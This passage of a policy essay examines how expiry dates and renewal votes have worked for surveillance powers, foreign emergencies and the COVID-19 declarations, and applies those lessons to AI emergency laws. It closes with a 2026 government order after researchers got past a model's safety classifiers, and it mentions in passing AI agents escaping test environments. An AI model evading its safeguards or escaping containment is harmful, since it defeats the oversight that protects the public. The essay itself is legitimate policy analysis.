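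Two of the original provisions stayed temporary. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. The other, section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation, such as a company's records. In 2004 Congress added a third power, which covered "lone wolf" foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress extended the three together on the dates recorded in Liu and in the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006).

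| New expiry date | Time added |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2006 | 5 weeks |
| 10 March 2006 | 5 weeks |
| 31 December 2009 | Nearly 4 years |
| 28 February 2010 | 2 months |
| 28 February 2011 | 1 year |
| 27 May 2011 | 3 months |
| 1 June 2015 | 4 years |
| 15 December 2019, after a one-day lapse | 4½ years |
| 15 March 2020 | 3 months |

Five of the nine extensions lasted three months or less. Congress mostly used these to gain time to negotiate a longer deal, rather than to scrutinize the powers more often. It attached two of the extensions to spending bills, so a member who wanted to end the surveillance powers would also have had to vote against funding the government.

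The 2015 extension was different because Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had revealed in 2013 that the agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. With the provisions about to expire, supporters could no longer get the votes to renew them without accepting changes. The provisions lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress enacted the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but added limits, including an end to bulk collection. The House had passed it by 338 to 88, and the Senate agreed by 67 to 32.

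This is probably the best evidence on record for expiry dates. Critics of bulk collection could have proposed the same limits without a deadline, but they would have had to get a bill past people who were content with the existing law. With the deadline, the law's supporters had to pass a bill to keep it. The deadline had also arrived several times before 2013 without producing these limits, so reform needed the leak as well.

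The three provisions finally ended in 2020, although Congress had not decided that the terrorist threat had passed. Both houses approved versions of a renewal that spring, but they never agreed on a common text, and Donald Trump threatened a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired. After they expired, investigators could still use them in investigations that began before 15 March 2020 or for offences that took place before that date.

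### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American communications companies. A special court approved the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and agencies did not need a separate order for each target. They had nearly 350,000 targets a year and also collected messages between some of those targets and Americans.

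The power began as a stopgap, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 with a 180-day expiry date. The act lapsed in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with section 702, which had much longer to run before its first expiry date. Every later renewal also had an expiry date.

| Decision | House vote | Senate vote | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | 31 December 2012 |
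| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | 31 December 2017 |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | 31 December 2023 |
| December 2023 | Part of the annual defence bill | Part of the annual defence bill | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | 20 April 2026 |
| 17 April 2026 | Voice vote | Voice vote | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | 261–111 | Passed | 12 June 2026 |

Until 2026, the expiry dates led Congress to revise the power more than to question whether it should exist. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress has generally made its changes to the law when renewing it. In 2024, for example, Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also required yearly training for FBI staff who search the data and tightened oversight of searches about politicians, journalists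 and religious groups.

The same law also widened the power. The government could now demand help from many more businesses, including service providers that merely have access to equipment carrying or storing communications. It could also collect information about the international drug trade. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) told Congress that the new definition of a provider had vastly expanded the programme's potential reach, though others thought the effect would be modest. A deadline lets critics demand limits and agencies ask for more power, and a bill that does both can attract votes from both sides. According to a fact sheet from Representative Jim Himes, who supports the programme, 147 House Democrats voted for the 2024 renewal.

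FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which is some evidence that the limits worked. But the count is doubtful. Goitein warned that the FBI had failed to track all its searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law required.

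### Why section 702 lapsed in 2026

In April 2026 Trump wanted surveillance powers renewed for 18 months without changes. House Republican leaders first offered a five-year renewal with revisions, which failed, and then the 18-month version. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block that too. Shortly after 2 a.m. the House agreed by voice vote to a ten-day extension.

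On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power until 2029. The bill added written justifications for searches and prison sentences of up to five years for deliberate misuse. It also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, a measure unrelated to surveillance that made the bill "dead on arrival" in the Senate, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The Senate sent back a 45-day stopgap instead, and on 5 June it voted 52 to 47 against taking up the longer renewal.

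Six days later the House rejected another short extension, by 198 votes to 218, and left for recess. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was acting director of national intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, nearly 18 years after Congress created it.

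The power did expire, but this is hard to read as a judgement that the country no longer needed it. A majority of the House had voted for renewal six weeks earlier, and many opponents wanted to keep the programme but require warrants for searches about Americans. Distrust of the person running a surveillance programme is a legitimate reason to withhold the power, but the digital currency ban was a much worse reason for a renewal to fail.

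The PATRIOT Act provisions lapsed because of a similar deadlock in 2020, and an order that keeps a dangerous AI model offline could lapse the same way. The ARTICLE ONE Act would reduce this risk by keeping unrelated measures out of its resolution of approval. The Act would not help if members of Congress agreed that the model was dangerous but disagreed about which powers to approve.

### Collection after the law expired

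The lapse has so far changed little in practice. The surveillance court approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026, and by law, orders already in effect continue until their own expiry dates. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008, after the Protect America Act lapsed, the court ruled that a company could not ignore an order simply because the statute behind it had expired.

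Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared companies might stop cooperating. If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally have to seek a court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

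The agencies might also look for another legal basis. Before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance to fill the gap. An expiry date is much weaker if officials can continue the same activity under a different authority.

An AI emergency law could easily create the same delay. Suppose the law expired on 1 June 2027 and let officials issue one-year orders. An order issued on 31 May 2027 could keep a company's model offline until the end of May 2028, almost a year after the law expired. Congress might accept this for a ban on publishing a model's weights, since a sudden lapse could do permanent harm. It could require most other orders to end no later than perhaps 30 days after the law expires, which would leave time to wind them down.

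As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not restored section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Warner thinks a renewal can pass only as part of a larger bill. *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (Common Dreams) reports that more than two dozen civil liberties groups have urged leaders to keep it out of "must-pass legislation". The groups want a separate debate and a vote on a warrant requirement.

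Members of Congress may also have to vote on renewal without the best evidence. The administration had to publish the surveillance court's March ruling, or a summary of it, by 13 September. In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that it had not done so and accused it of seeking renewal while keeping Congress and the public "in the dark". In an AI emergency, Congress could postpone a renewal vote until the president released the required evidence, but this would help only if the power lapsed in the meantime.

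### France, Canada and Britain

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Under a 1955 law, the government needs an act of parliament to keep one in force beyond 12 days. The National Assembly approved the first extension, of three months, by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month. That evening, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, parliament had extended the emergency by six months, with the Assembly voting 489 to 26 in favour.

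Parliament extended the emergency after Nice in response to new evidence, which is how renewal should work. But terrorism remained a danger throughout, and legislators had no stated test for how much danger was normal. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after nearly two years, when a new anti-terrorism law was ready to replace it. The law let officials set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes, though a judge now had to approve the searches. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

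France's emergency declaration ended after short periods and repeated votes, but the expiry date led France to move some emergency powers into ordinary law. Police could restrict a person's movements in 2015 and still could in 2022, although the later law had narrower rules and more judicial control.

Canada's emergency was much shorter. Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022 against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings with trucks. It could then ban some gatherings and have banks freeze accounts without a court order. The declaration would have expired after 30 days. The House of Commons approved it on 21 February, by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it two days later while the Senate was still debating it.

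The approaching Senate vote may have encouraged Trudeau to end the emergency, but by then police had also cleared the streets of Ottawa, and officials and voters could see that the blockade was over. An AI emergency would seldom end that visibly, so Canada's speed is weak evidence that a 30-day limit would end one as quickly.

The Canadian law also requires an inquiry after every emergency. Judge Paul Rouleau, who led this one, concluded with some reluctance in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024, holding that the declaration was unreasonable and that some measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. These reviews could not shorten an emergency that had already ended, but a government that knows it will have to explain itself may be more careful next time.

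Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. Members voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed to keep them again in October 2021 without a counted vote. They could not remove one power and keep the rest, which made it awkward to oppose the powers they disliked.

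The votes also covered less than many people assumed. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, so voting down the Coronavirus Act would have left the restrictions on daily life in place. An AI review could fail for the same reason if members voted on the emergency declaration while export-control law kept a company's model offline.

### Two opioid emergencies

The United States has had a public health emergency over opioids since 26 October 2017. Health secretaries under Trump and Joe Biden renewed it every 90 days, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. renewed it again in March 2025, more than seven years after it began. Secretaries kept renewing it while yearly overdose deaths rose from about 70,000 to about 110,000, and after deaths fell to about 80,000 in 2024.

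Most people would call 80,000 deaths a year an emergency, so one can't call these renewals unreasonable. But officials renewed the emergency whether deaths were rising or falling, so the decision every 90 days seems to have depended very little on recent evidence. No one had said what level of deaths would end the emergency.

Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf declared an opioid emergency in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days. In May 2021 the state's voters amended its constitution so that a governor's emergency would end after 21 days unless the legislature extended it. The amendment also barred the governor from declaring a new emergency over substantially the same facts without the legislature's approval. Wolf asked for an extension that August, Republican leaders declined, and the emergency ended.

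The subject and the 90-day renewals had been the same, so the need for a vote probably made the difference. But thousands of Pennsylvanians were still dying of overdoses every year, and the legislature was also in a long dispute with Wolf, a Democrat, over his COVID-19 powers. The new rule made it possible to end the emergency, but the case does not show that it ended at the right time.

In 2021, Kentucky's legislature also overrode its governor's veto to limit his use of emergency powers to 30 days without legislative approval. After the state's supreme court let the limit take effect, Governor Andy Beshear called legislators back for a special session in September. They extended the state's COVID-19 emergency until January 2022 but took away his power to require masks statewide. An AI law could similarly let legislators keep a release ban while lifting a shutdown.

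### When permanent law arrives

An emergency sometimes continues even after legislators pass the permanent law meant to replace it. When the main export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, Bush issued Executive Order 13222 to keep the controls in force under emergency powers. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018, but Trump and Biden kept renewing the emergency each year.

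They had a legal reason, because Congress had left in place a few sections of the old statute, on sanctions over missiles and chemical and biological weapons, that still depended on emergency powers. Those few sections kept in force an emergency that Bush had declared for a much larger purpose. Congress could have moved them into the new law and ended the emergency on the same day.

The emergency in Biden's Executive Order 14105 could soon test this again. He declared it in August 2023 over American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some of these investments, including those in certain AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Biden and Trump both renewed the emergency. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence bill to give the Treasury separate authority over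 such investments, so a president who lets new rules replace the old ones should have less need for an emergency.

An AI law that ends an emergency "when Congress passes permanent rules" could have the same problem. The permanent law would have to list the emergency orders it replaces, carry over any that are still needed, and state the date the emergency ends. Otherwise officials could cite one leftover order as a reason to renew everything.

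### What makes an expiry date work

The federal opioid emergency has lasted for years despite its 90-day limit, because health secretaries can renew it alone. Requiring legislators to vote on renewal matters more than setting a short time limit, as Pennsylvania showed. The vote matters most when legislators can amend or refuse individual powers, but in Britain they could only accept or reject the powers as a package.

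Evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as expiry dates. The Snowden disclosures changed the PATRIOT Act debate and the attack in Nice changed the French one, though in opposite directions. A renewal law could require new evidence each time, such as test results since the last vote, so that legislators would not have to wait for a leak or an attack. Pennsylvania also had a rule, like the one in the ARTICLE ONE Act, that kept the governor from simply redeclaring the emergency.

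Renewal becomes routine partly because terrorism, espionage and drug addiction never end completely, so officials can always point to some remaining danger. Agencies also come to depend on the power. The government has said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. A member of Congress who votes against renewal risks being blamed for the next attack, and congressional leaders make renewal politically easier still by putting it in a defence or spending bill.

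Some of these pressures to renew would probably be weaker for AI. People under secret surveillance can't lobby against it because they don't know about it, but a company whose model has been shut down would fight each renewal. Expiry dates might therefore end AI shutdowns more often than they have ended surveillance, including some shutdowns that should continue.

These are all single cases, and each can support more than one conclusion. Supporters of expiry dates can point to the 2015 reforms and the 2026 lapse, and sceptics to the 14 permanent PATRIOT Act provisions and France's 2017 law. American states could provide a better test, because some limited their governors' emergencies after 2020 and others did not. Researchers could compare how long emergencies lasted in both groups before and after the change, leaving out the COVID-19 emergencies that prompted it. They would have to count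 new declarations on the same subject and orders that continued under other laws, or a state might appear to have ended an emergency that it had only renamed.

They would also need to separate states where one party held both the governorship and the legislature from states where control was divided. If the limits shortened emergencies only under divided control, the effect would mostly reflect hostility between governors and legislators. If emergencies also became shorter under one-party control, the case for expiry dates would be much stronger, provided independent experts agreed that the danger had passed in most of those emergencies.

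## What the end of the COVID-19 emergencies showed

In the spring of 2023 the United States ended two COVID-19 emergencies 31 days apart. Congress ended one by passing a joint resolution, and the health secretary let the other expire. Several other COVID-19 declarations remain in force in December 2026. These declarations came from different laws and had different ways of ending, though people called all of them "the emergency".

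### Four kinds of declaration

The public health emergency let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relax its rules for hospitals, doctors and insurers. Congress had also set some benefits to expire when the public health emergency ended, and some agencies had tied their own temporary rules to the national emergency.

Emergency-use declarations let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise tests, drugs, vaccines and equipment that it has not approved through its usual process. A declaration under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) protects people who make, distribute or administer such products from most lawsuits. The table also includes the global emergency that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared.

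| Declaration | Began | Renewals | End, or status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | 13 | Expired on 11 May 2023 |
| National emergency | 13 March 2020 | 3 | Congress ended it on 10 April 2023 |
| Emergency use of medical devices (three declarations) | February and March 2020 | None needed | In force until 26 December 2026 |
| Emergency use of drugs and biological products | 27 March 2020 | None needed | In force until 29 June 2027 |
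| PREP Act liability protection | March 2020 | Extended by amendment, most recently in December 2024 | In force until 31 December 2029 |
| WHO global emergency | 30 January 2020 | Reviewed about every three months | Ended on 5 May 2023 |

### How Congress ended the national emergency

The single operative sentence of H.J. Res. 7 terminated the national emergency that Donald Trump had declared in March 2020. In the House debate of 1 February 2023, printed in the Congressional Record as *Relating to a National Emergency Declared by the President* (2023), the resolution's sponsor, Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, complained that the House had never voted on the COVID-19 emergency or debated ending it. If so, the House had missed five of the six-monthly reviews it was required to hold.

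The Senate voted to end the emergency in March 2022, by 48 to 47, and again that November, by 62 to 36 (Michigan Capitol Confidential, *Biden signs bill terminating COVID emergency*, 2023). House Democratic leaders did not bring either resolution to the floor. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and scheduled a vote within weeks.

Joe Biden planned to end both COVID-19 emergencies on 11 May 2023, and the White House objected to ending them abruptly. On 30 January, its Office of Management and Budget warned in a *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023) that doing so would cause "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty" in health care and lift restrictions at the Mexican border before new policies were ready.

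Most of these warnings were about the public health emergency, which H.J. Res. 7 did not affect. A separate bill, H.R. 382, would have ended that emergency immediately. The House passed it on 31 January, but the Senate never voted on it.

Democrats who opposed H.J. Res. 7 listed fewer harms. Representative Rick Larsen of Washington told the House that laid-off workers would lose extra time to sign up for their old employer's health insurance. Some federal prisoners might have to return from home confinement, courts would lose video hearings, and rail workers would lose certain sickness and unemployment benefits.

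The House passed the resolution on 1 February by 229 votes to 197, with 11 Democrats in favour, and the Senate passed it on 29 March by 68 to 23, according to Roll Call's *Senate votes to overturn COVID-19 national emergency order* (2023). Gosar had told colleagues that the National Emergencies Act required the Senate to vote within 18 days, but the Senate took 56.

Biden still opposed the resolution but indicated that he would not veto it, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Biden Terminates COVID-19 National Emergency Declaration*. He signed it on 10 April. He could probably have kept the emergency until May by vetoing the resolution. The Senate had enough votes to override a veto, but supporters in the House would have fallen 55 votes short if members had voted as they did in February. This is the only time Congress has ended a national emergency, and even then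 it needed the president's cooperation.

Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, claimed that Biden had named an end date only because the House had scheduled a vote. The timing fits, since OMB published the date the day before the House began voting. But HHS had long promised 60 days' notice before ending the public health emergency, so officials must have expected to name a date eventually, and the vote may have determined when they did.

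### How the public health emergency expired

Xavier Becerra, the health secretary, used the emergency's expiry date to give notice of its expected end. His previous renewal ran until 11 April 2023, but on 9 February he told governors that he was renewing the emergency from 11 February, two months early, so that the new 90-day period would end on 11 May. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS releases roadmap out of public health emergency* reports that he expected this renewal to be the last and pointed out that he was giving 90 days' notice instead of 60.

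The same day, HHS published a list of what would change and what would not. Its *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* lists the more detailed instructions that the department sent governors and health providers over the next three months. In March, for example, Becerra urged governors to keep eligible people from losing health insurance. He let the emergency lapse on 11 May.

The 90-day limit did little to shorten this emergency, which lasted more than three years. But it was useful at the end, because Becerra could announce a final renewal and everyone knew when the rules would change.

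### Which criteria the two governments of health used

In its *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Transition Roadmap*, HHS cited "current COVID-19 trends" to explain its decision. Since the peak of the Omicron wave in January 2022, reported cases had fallen by 92 per cent, deaths by more than 80 per cent and new hospital admissions by nearly 80 per cent. HHS also credited vaccination, as nearly 270 million Americans had received at least one dose.

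These are good reasons, but HHS had not said in advance how far deaths or admissions would have to fall, so they were not exit criteria. It also measured the decline from the peak of a very large wave, which would make almost any later month look like a success.

Without a threshold, the decision is hard to compare with others. Larsen said that nearly 4,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 in the last week of January 2023. At that rate the disease would have killed about 200,000 people a year, more than twice the number of overdose deaths that HHS still treated as an emergency in 2025. Both decisions may be defensible, but HHS gave no common standard for checking them.

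Biden had also said on television in September 2022 that "the pandemic is over", but Becerra renewed the emergency in October, January and February. Republicans quoted the remark repeatedly in the House debate, and the renewals may understandably have confused voters.

The WHO had a clearer test. Under the International Health Regulations, a global health emergency must be an extraordinary event, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The WHO's emergency committee of outside experts considered these three criteria on 4 May 2023. It then advised the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who made the decision to end the emergency.

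The committee looked at falling deaths, hospital admissions and intensive-care admissions, and at high levels of immunity from infection and vaccination. New variants did not appear to cause more severe disease. According to the WHO report of the meeting, the global risk was still high and the virus would keep spreading and changing, but it was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". Tedros ended the emergency the next day.

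The WHO used the same criteria to end the emergency as to declare it, which is an advantage over the American approach because anyone could see which questions the experts had to answer. The criteria still left plenty of room for judgement. *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that at the previous meeting, in January, the committee kept the emergency in place partly to maintain the world's attention. That may be worthwhile, but it is not one of the three criteria.

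An AI law should be careful about copying the word "extraordinary". By May 2023 COVID-19 had become both more familiar and less deadly, but AI incidents could become familiar without becoming less dangerous. If AI agents escaped their test environments every month, escapes would no longer be extraordinary, but that would be a poor reason to lift restrictions.

The WHO also checked what ending the emergency would affect. Vaccines and tests with its emergency listing would keep that status, and the international vaccine programme COVAX would keep supplying funded doses through 2023. Tedros said he would call another emergency committee if COVID-19 "once again put our world in peril", according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Ending the emergency was less risky because the WHO could declare another.

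### When the emergency measures ended

In the United States, the measures that people associated with the emergency ended over nearly two years. The table gives the dates HHS announced in February 2023, except the date for Title 42, a border policy that ended with the public health emergency.

| Measure | End date |
|---|---|
| States' duty to keep people on Medicaid in return for extra money | 31 March 2023 |
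| Title 42 border restrictions | 11 May 2023 |
| HHS's power to require COVID-19 test results from laboratories | 11 May 2023 |
| Private insurers' duty to pay for COVID-19 tests in full | 11 May 2023 |
| Some Medicaid waivers for states | Six months after the emergency |
| Existing rules on hospital COVID-19 reporting | 30 April 2024 |
| Larger take-home doses for methadone patients | 11 May 2024, unless made permanent first |
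| Free COVID-19 tests under Medicaid | 30 September 2024 |
| Most Medicare telehealth rules | December 2024 |

Staggering the dates gave people time to adjust to each change, but they could no longer tell which rules applied just from knowing that the emergency was over. A hospital manager in June 2023 had to know that the old billing rules were back, that some of the old telehealth rules were not, and that daily data reports might soon become less frequent.

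### The Medicaid unwinding

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes, which states run with federal money. In March 2020 Congress offered states extra funding if they kept people enrolled until the end of the month in which the public health emergency ended. States therefore largely stopped checking whether people still qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* that enrolment in Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023.

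This arrangement protected people in a pandemic, but it meant that each decision to renew the emergency for 90 days had consequences unrelated to the virus. If Becerra had let the emergency lapse in 2022, states would have lost extra funding and started checking the eligibility of tens of millions of people.

In December 2022, Congress passed a spending law that ended Medicaid's enrolment condition on 31 March 2023, whether or not the emergency was still in force, and gradually reduced the extra money. HHS therefore listed Medicaid eligibility checks among the things that the end of the emergency would not affect.

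This weakens the White House's objection to the House bills. OMB warned on 30 January that a sudden end to the emergency could leave tens of millions of people at risk of losing their insurance. Ten days later, HHS told governors that the checks would begin on a schedule separate from the emergency's. Ending the emergency early might still have confused states, as OMB argued, but Congress had already removed the most serious danger.

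States had 14 months to finish the Medicaid eligibility checks, a process officials called the unwinding. At least ten were still working on them in June 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Lessons learned from the Medicaid unwinding period* (2024). By September 2024 states had completed 89 million checks and removed about 27 million people, or 30 per cent of those checked, according to GAO figures reported in *GAO Releases Report on Medicaid Disenrollments During Unwinding* (2025) by ANCOR, an association of disability service providers.

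Enrolment had fallen 15 million from its peak by October 2024, much less than 27 million. It was then about 79 million, still above the level before the pandemic. Many of the people states removed must have come back, or others must have joined.

Some of those 27 million no longer qualified because, for example, they earned more or had grown too old for children's coverage. Others lost coverage for procedural reasons, meaning they had not completed the process and the state did not know whether they still qualified. A mother who had moved in 2021 might never have received the form and could lose her insurance even though her income had not changed.

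When enrolment had fallen by almost 10 million, about 70 per cent of removals were procedural, according to a brief from Agilian, a company that sells services in this field. If that share held until September 2024, states removed about 19 million people without finding them ineligible. This is a rough estimate, because the brief draws on other organisations' work and the share varied a lot between states.

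GAO mainly blamed the way states carried out the Medicaid eligibility checks. Its *Medicaid* (2024) reported that some states had wrongly removed people and that states had failed to follow long-standing federal requirements. According to the Northern Plains Independent, GAO called the process "complex" and "vulnerable to error" and thought the scale of the task had made this worse. States had to restart a difficult process for 94 million people after largely suspending it for three years.

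GAO also recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, write down what it had learned and use it to improve its oversight of states. The agency agreed, but its officials said they had not made further progress because they were still busy with the unwinding.

More notice can only partly solve the problem GAO described. States knew in December 2022 that checks could begin in the spring, but a few more months would not have been enough to fix a computer system that had been applying the wrong rule for years. An AI emergency could leave similar problems. If hospitals spent a year without an AI system, staff might forget how to use it safely, and its connections to patient records might stop working. A wind-down would therefore need a trial run as well as an end date.

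### Telehealth, disease data and the border

Telehealth was a fairly successful part of the wind-down. Congress had already extended most of Medicare's telehealth rules to the end of 2024, so patients could keep seeing doctors by video when the emergency expired. But Congress then kept granting temporary extensions instead of settling the matter, and the rules lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. If a benefit has its own expiry date, the emergency doesn't have to be extended to preserve it, but the benefit can still lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

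Disease reporting went less well. HHS lost its express power to require test results from laboratories, and it warned in the roadmap that this could make it hard to calculate the share of tests that were positive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to replace the system's requirements on vaccination data with voluntary agreements with states. Hospital reporting stayed compulsory until 30 April 2024, then was voluntary until a new federal rule made it compulsory again on 1 November 2024.

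For six months, the government had weaker information about whether the disease was coming back. Tedros told the WHO committee in May 2023 that countries worldwide were also reporting much less than before. I think this was a mistake, and that lawmakers can avoid it fairly easily.

An AI law could keep incident reporting and access to a company's test records in force for a year or two after a restriction is lifted.

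From March 2020, officials used Title 42, a public health law, to turn migrants away at the border without the usual asylum process. By 2023 the Biden administration wanted to stop, but orders from the Supreme Court and a district court in Louisiana kept the policy in place. The policy ended on 11 May, when the public health emergency expired and a new asylum rule took effect.

OMB opposed H.R. 382 partly because the bill would have ended Title 42, a border policy that the administration had tried to end. Many Republicans who wanted strict border controls voted for the bill. Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania reassured colleagues that the statute behind Title 42 did not mention the emergency declaration. He was right about the statute, but officials had tied the Title 42 order to the public health emergency. The policy therefore ended on a date Becerra had chosen for health care reasons,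 and no one had to decide whether it still made sense at the border.

### The declarations that outlived the emergency

Companies selling COVID-19 tests under emergency authorisations could keep selling them after the US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. HHS had confirmed that spring that the authorisations would continue, according to Citeline's *COVID-19 EUAs To Stay Active After Public Health Emergency Ends*. The FDA could still withdraw them individually, and in 2025 it revoked those for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines.

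On 29 June 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. decided that circumstances no longer justified the remaining COVID-19 declarations. HHS's reason was that approved COVID-19 treatments had become broadly available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). This resembles an exit criterion that is met once ordinary law has taken over, but HHS adopted it only when it announced the end of the declarations.

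Kennedy gave device makers 180 days and drug makers a year to seek ordinary approval. The drug Paxlovid shows why they need the time. The FDA has approved it for certain adults, but adolescents can get it only under the emergency authorisation, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. Unless the FDA approves that use by 29 June 2027, adolescents will lose authorised access to the drug.

The liability protection will last longest. Health Law Weekly's *HHS Extends PREP Act Immunity for COVID Vaccines Through 2029* (2024) reported that HHS extended it to the end of 2029 because COVID-19 still posed a "credible risk of a future public health emergency". That test is much easier to meet than one that requires a current emergency, and a virus that is still circulating may always meet it. Companies have good reason to want protection when they make vaccines quickly, but people who believe a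 product harmed them will have limited access to the courts for more than six years after the public health emergency ended.

### Did the benefits keep the emergency going?

Many Republicans thought the emergencies had lasted too long, and OMB's own statement partly supports that view. OMB pointed out that the declarations imposed no mask or vaccine mandates and did not restrict schools or businesses. It gave Medicaid, hospital billing, telehealth and the border as its reasons for waiting until May, and did not argue that the virus was still too dangerous.

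The order of events also fits this view. Congress separated Medicaid from the emergency at the end of December 2022, and the White House announced an end date about a month later. But the new Republican majority was scheduling its votes in the same month, so it is unclear from the timing which of the two mattered more. Health was also a reason to wait, since thousands of people were dying each week that winter. Internal HHS memos on the October and January renewals could help settle the question by showing whether officials discussed mainly Medicaid, which would strongly support the critics, or mainly hospital admissions, which would make the renewals look much more like a response to the disease.

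Supporters of the slower plan thought that advance notice had prevented worse disruption. Hospitals and other providers were working under hundreds of waivers and needed time to retrain staff and change their billing. The supporters' view is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The national emergency ended a month early without the wide disruption that OMB had predicted for an abrupt end, though fewer benefits depended on it and agencies had known since January that it would end soon.

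Comparing states could provide a better test of whether a longer wind-down would have helped, because GAO found that the results of the Medicaid unwinding varied significantly between them. If states that spread their eligibility checks over more months wrongly removed fewer people, the extra time helped. If the errors depended mostly on how well each state's systems worked, repairing those systems first would have done more good than a longer wind-down.

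By 2022, an abrupt end to the emergency could have hurt many people, but only because Congress had tied their Medicaid coverage to it in 2020. Congress could have given that protection its own end date from the start and extended it if the pandemic went on.

An AI emergency could easily create the same problem. Suppose officials took an AI system offline and Congress paid hospitals to hire extra staff "until the emergency ends". Even after engineers repaired the system, the hospitals would have a reason to ask for another renewal, because they would lose the funding when the emergency ended. If Congress instead paid for the staff until a fixed date or 60 days after the system came back, whichever was later, officials could end the emergency without immediately cutting off the hospitals' funding.

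## Can anyone tell when an AI emergency is over?

Officials could count deaths and hospital admissions when they ended the COVID-19 emergencies, but they may have no comparable measure for an AI emergency. In the closest real case, the US government barred foreign nationals from two AI models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction 18 days later. Outsiders still could not tell which change had persuaded the government to lift it.

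### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

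| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national's access; Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the remaining controls |
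| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials about the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

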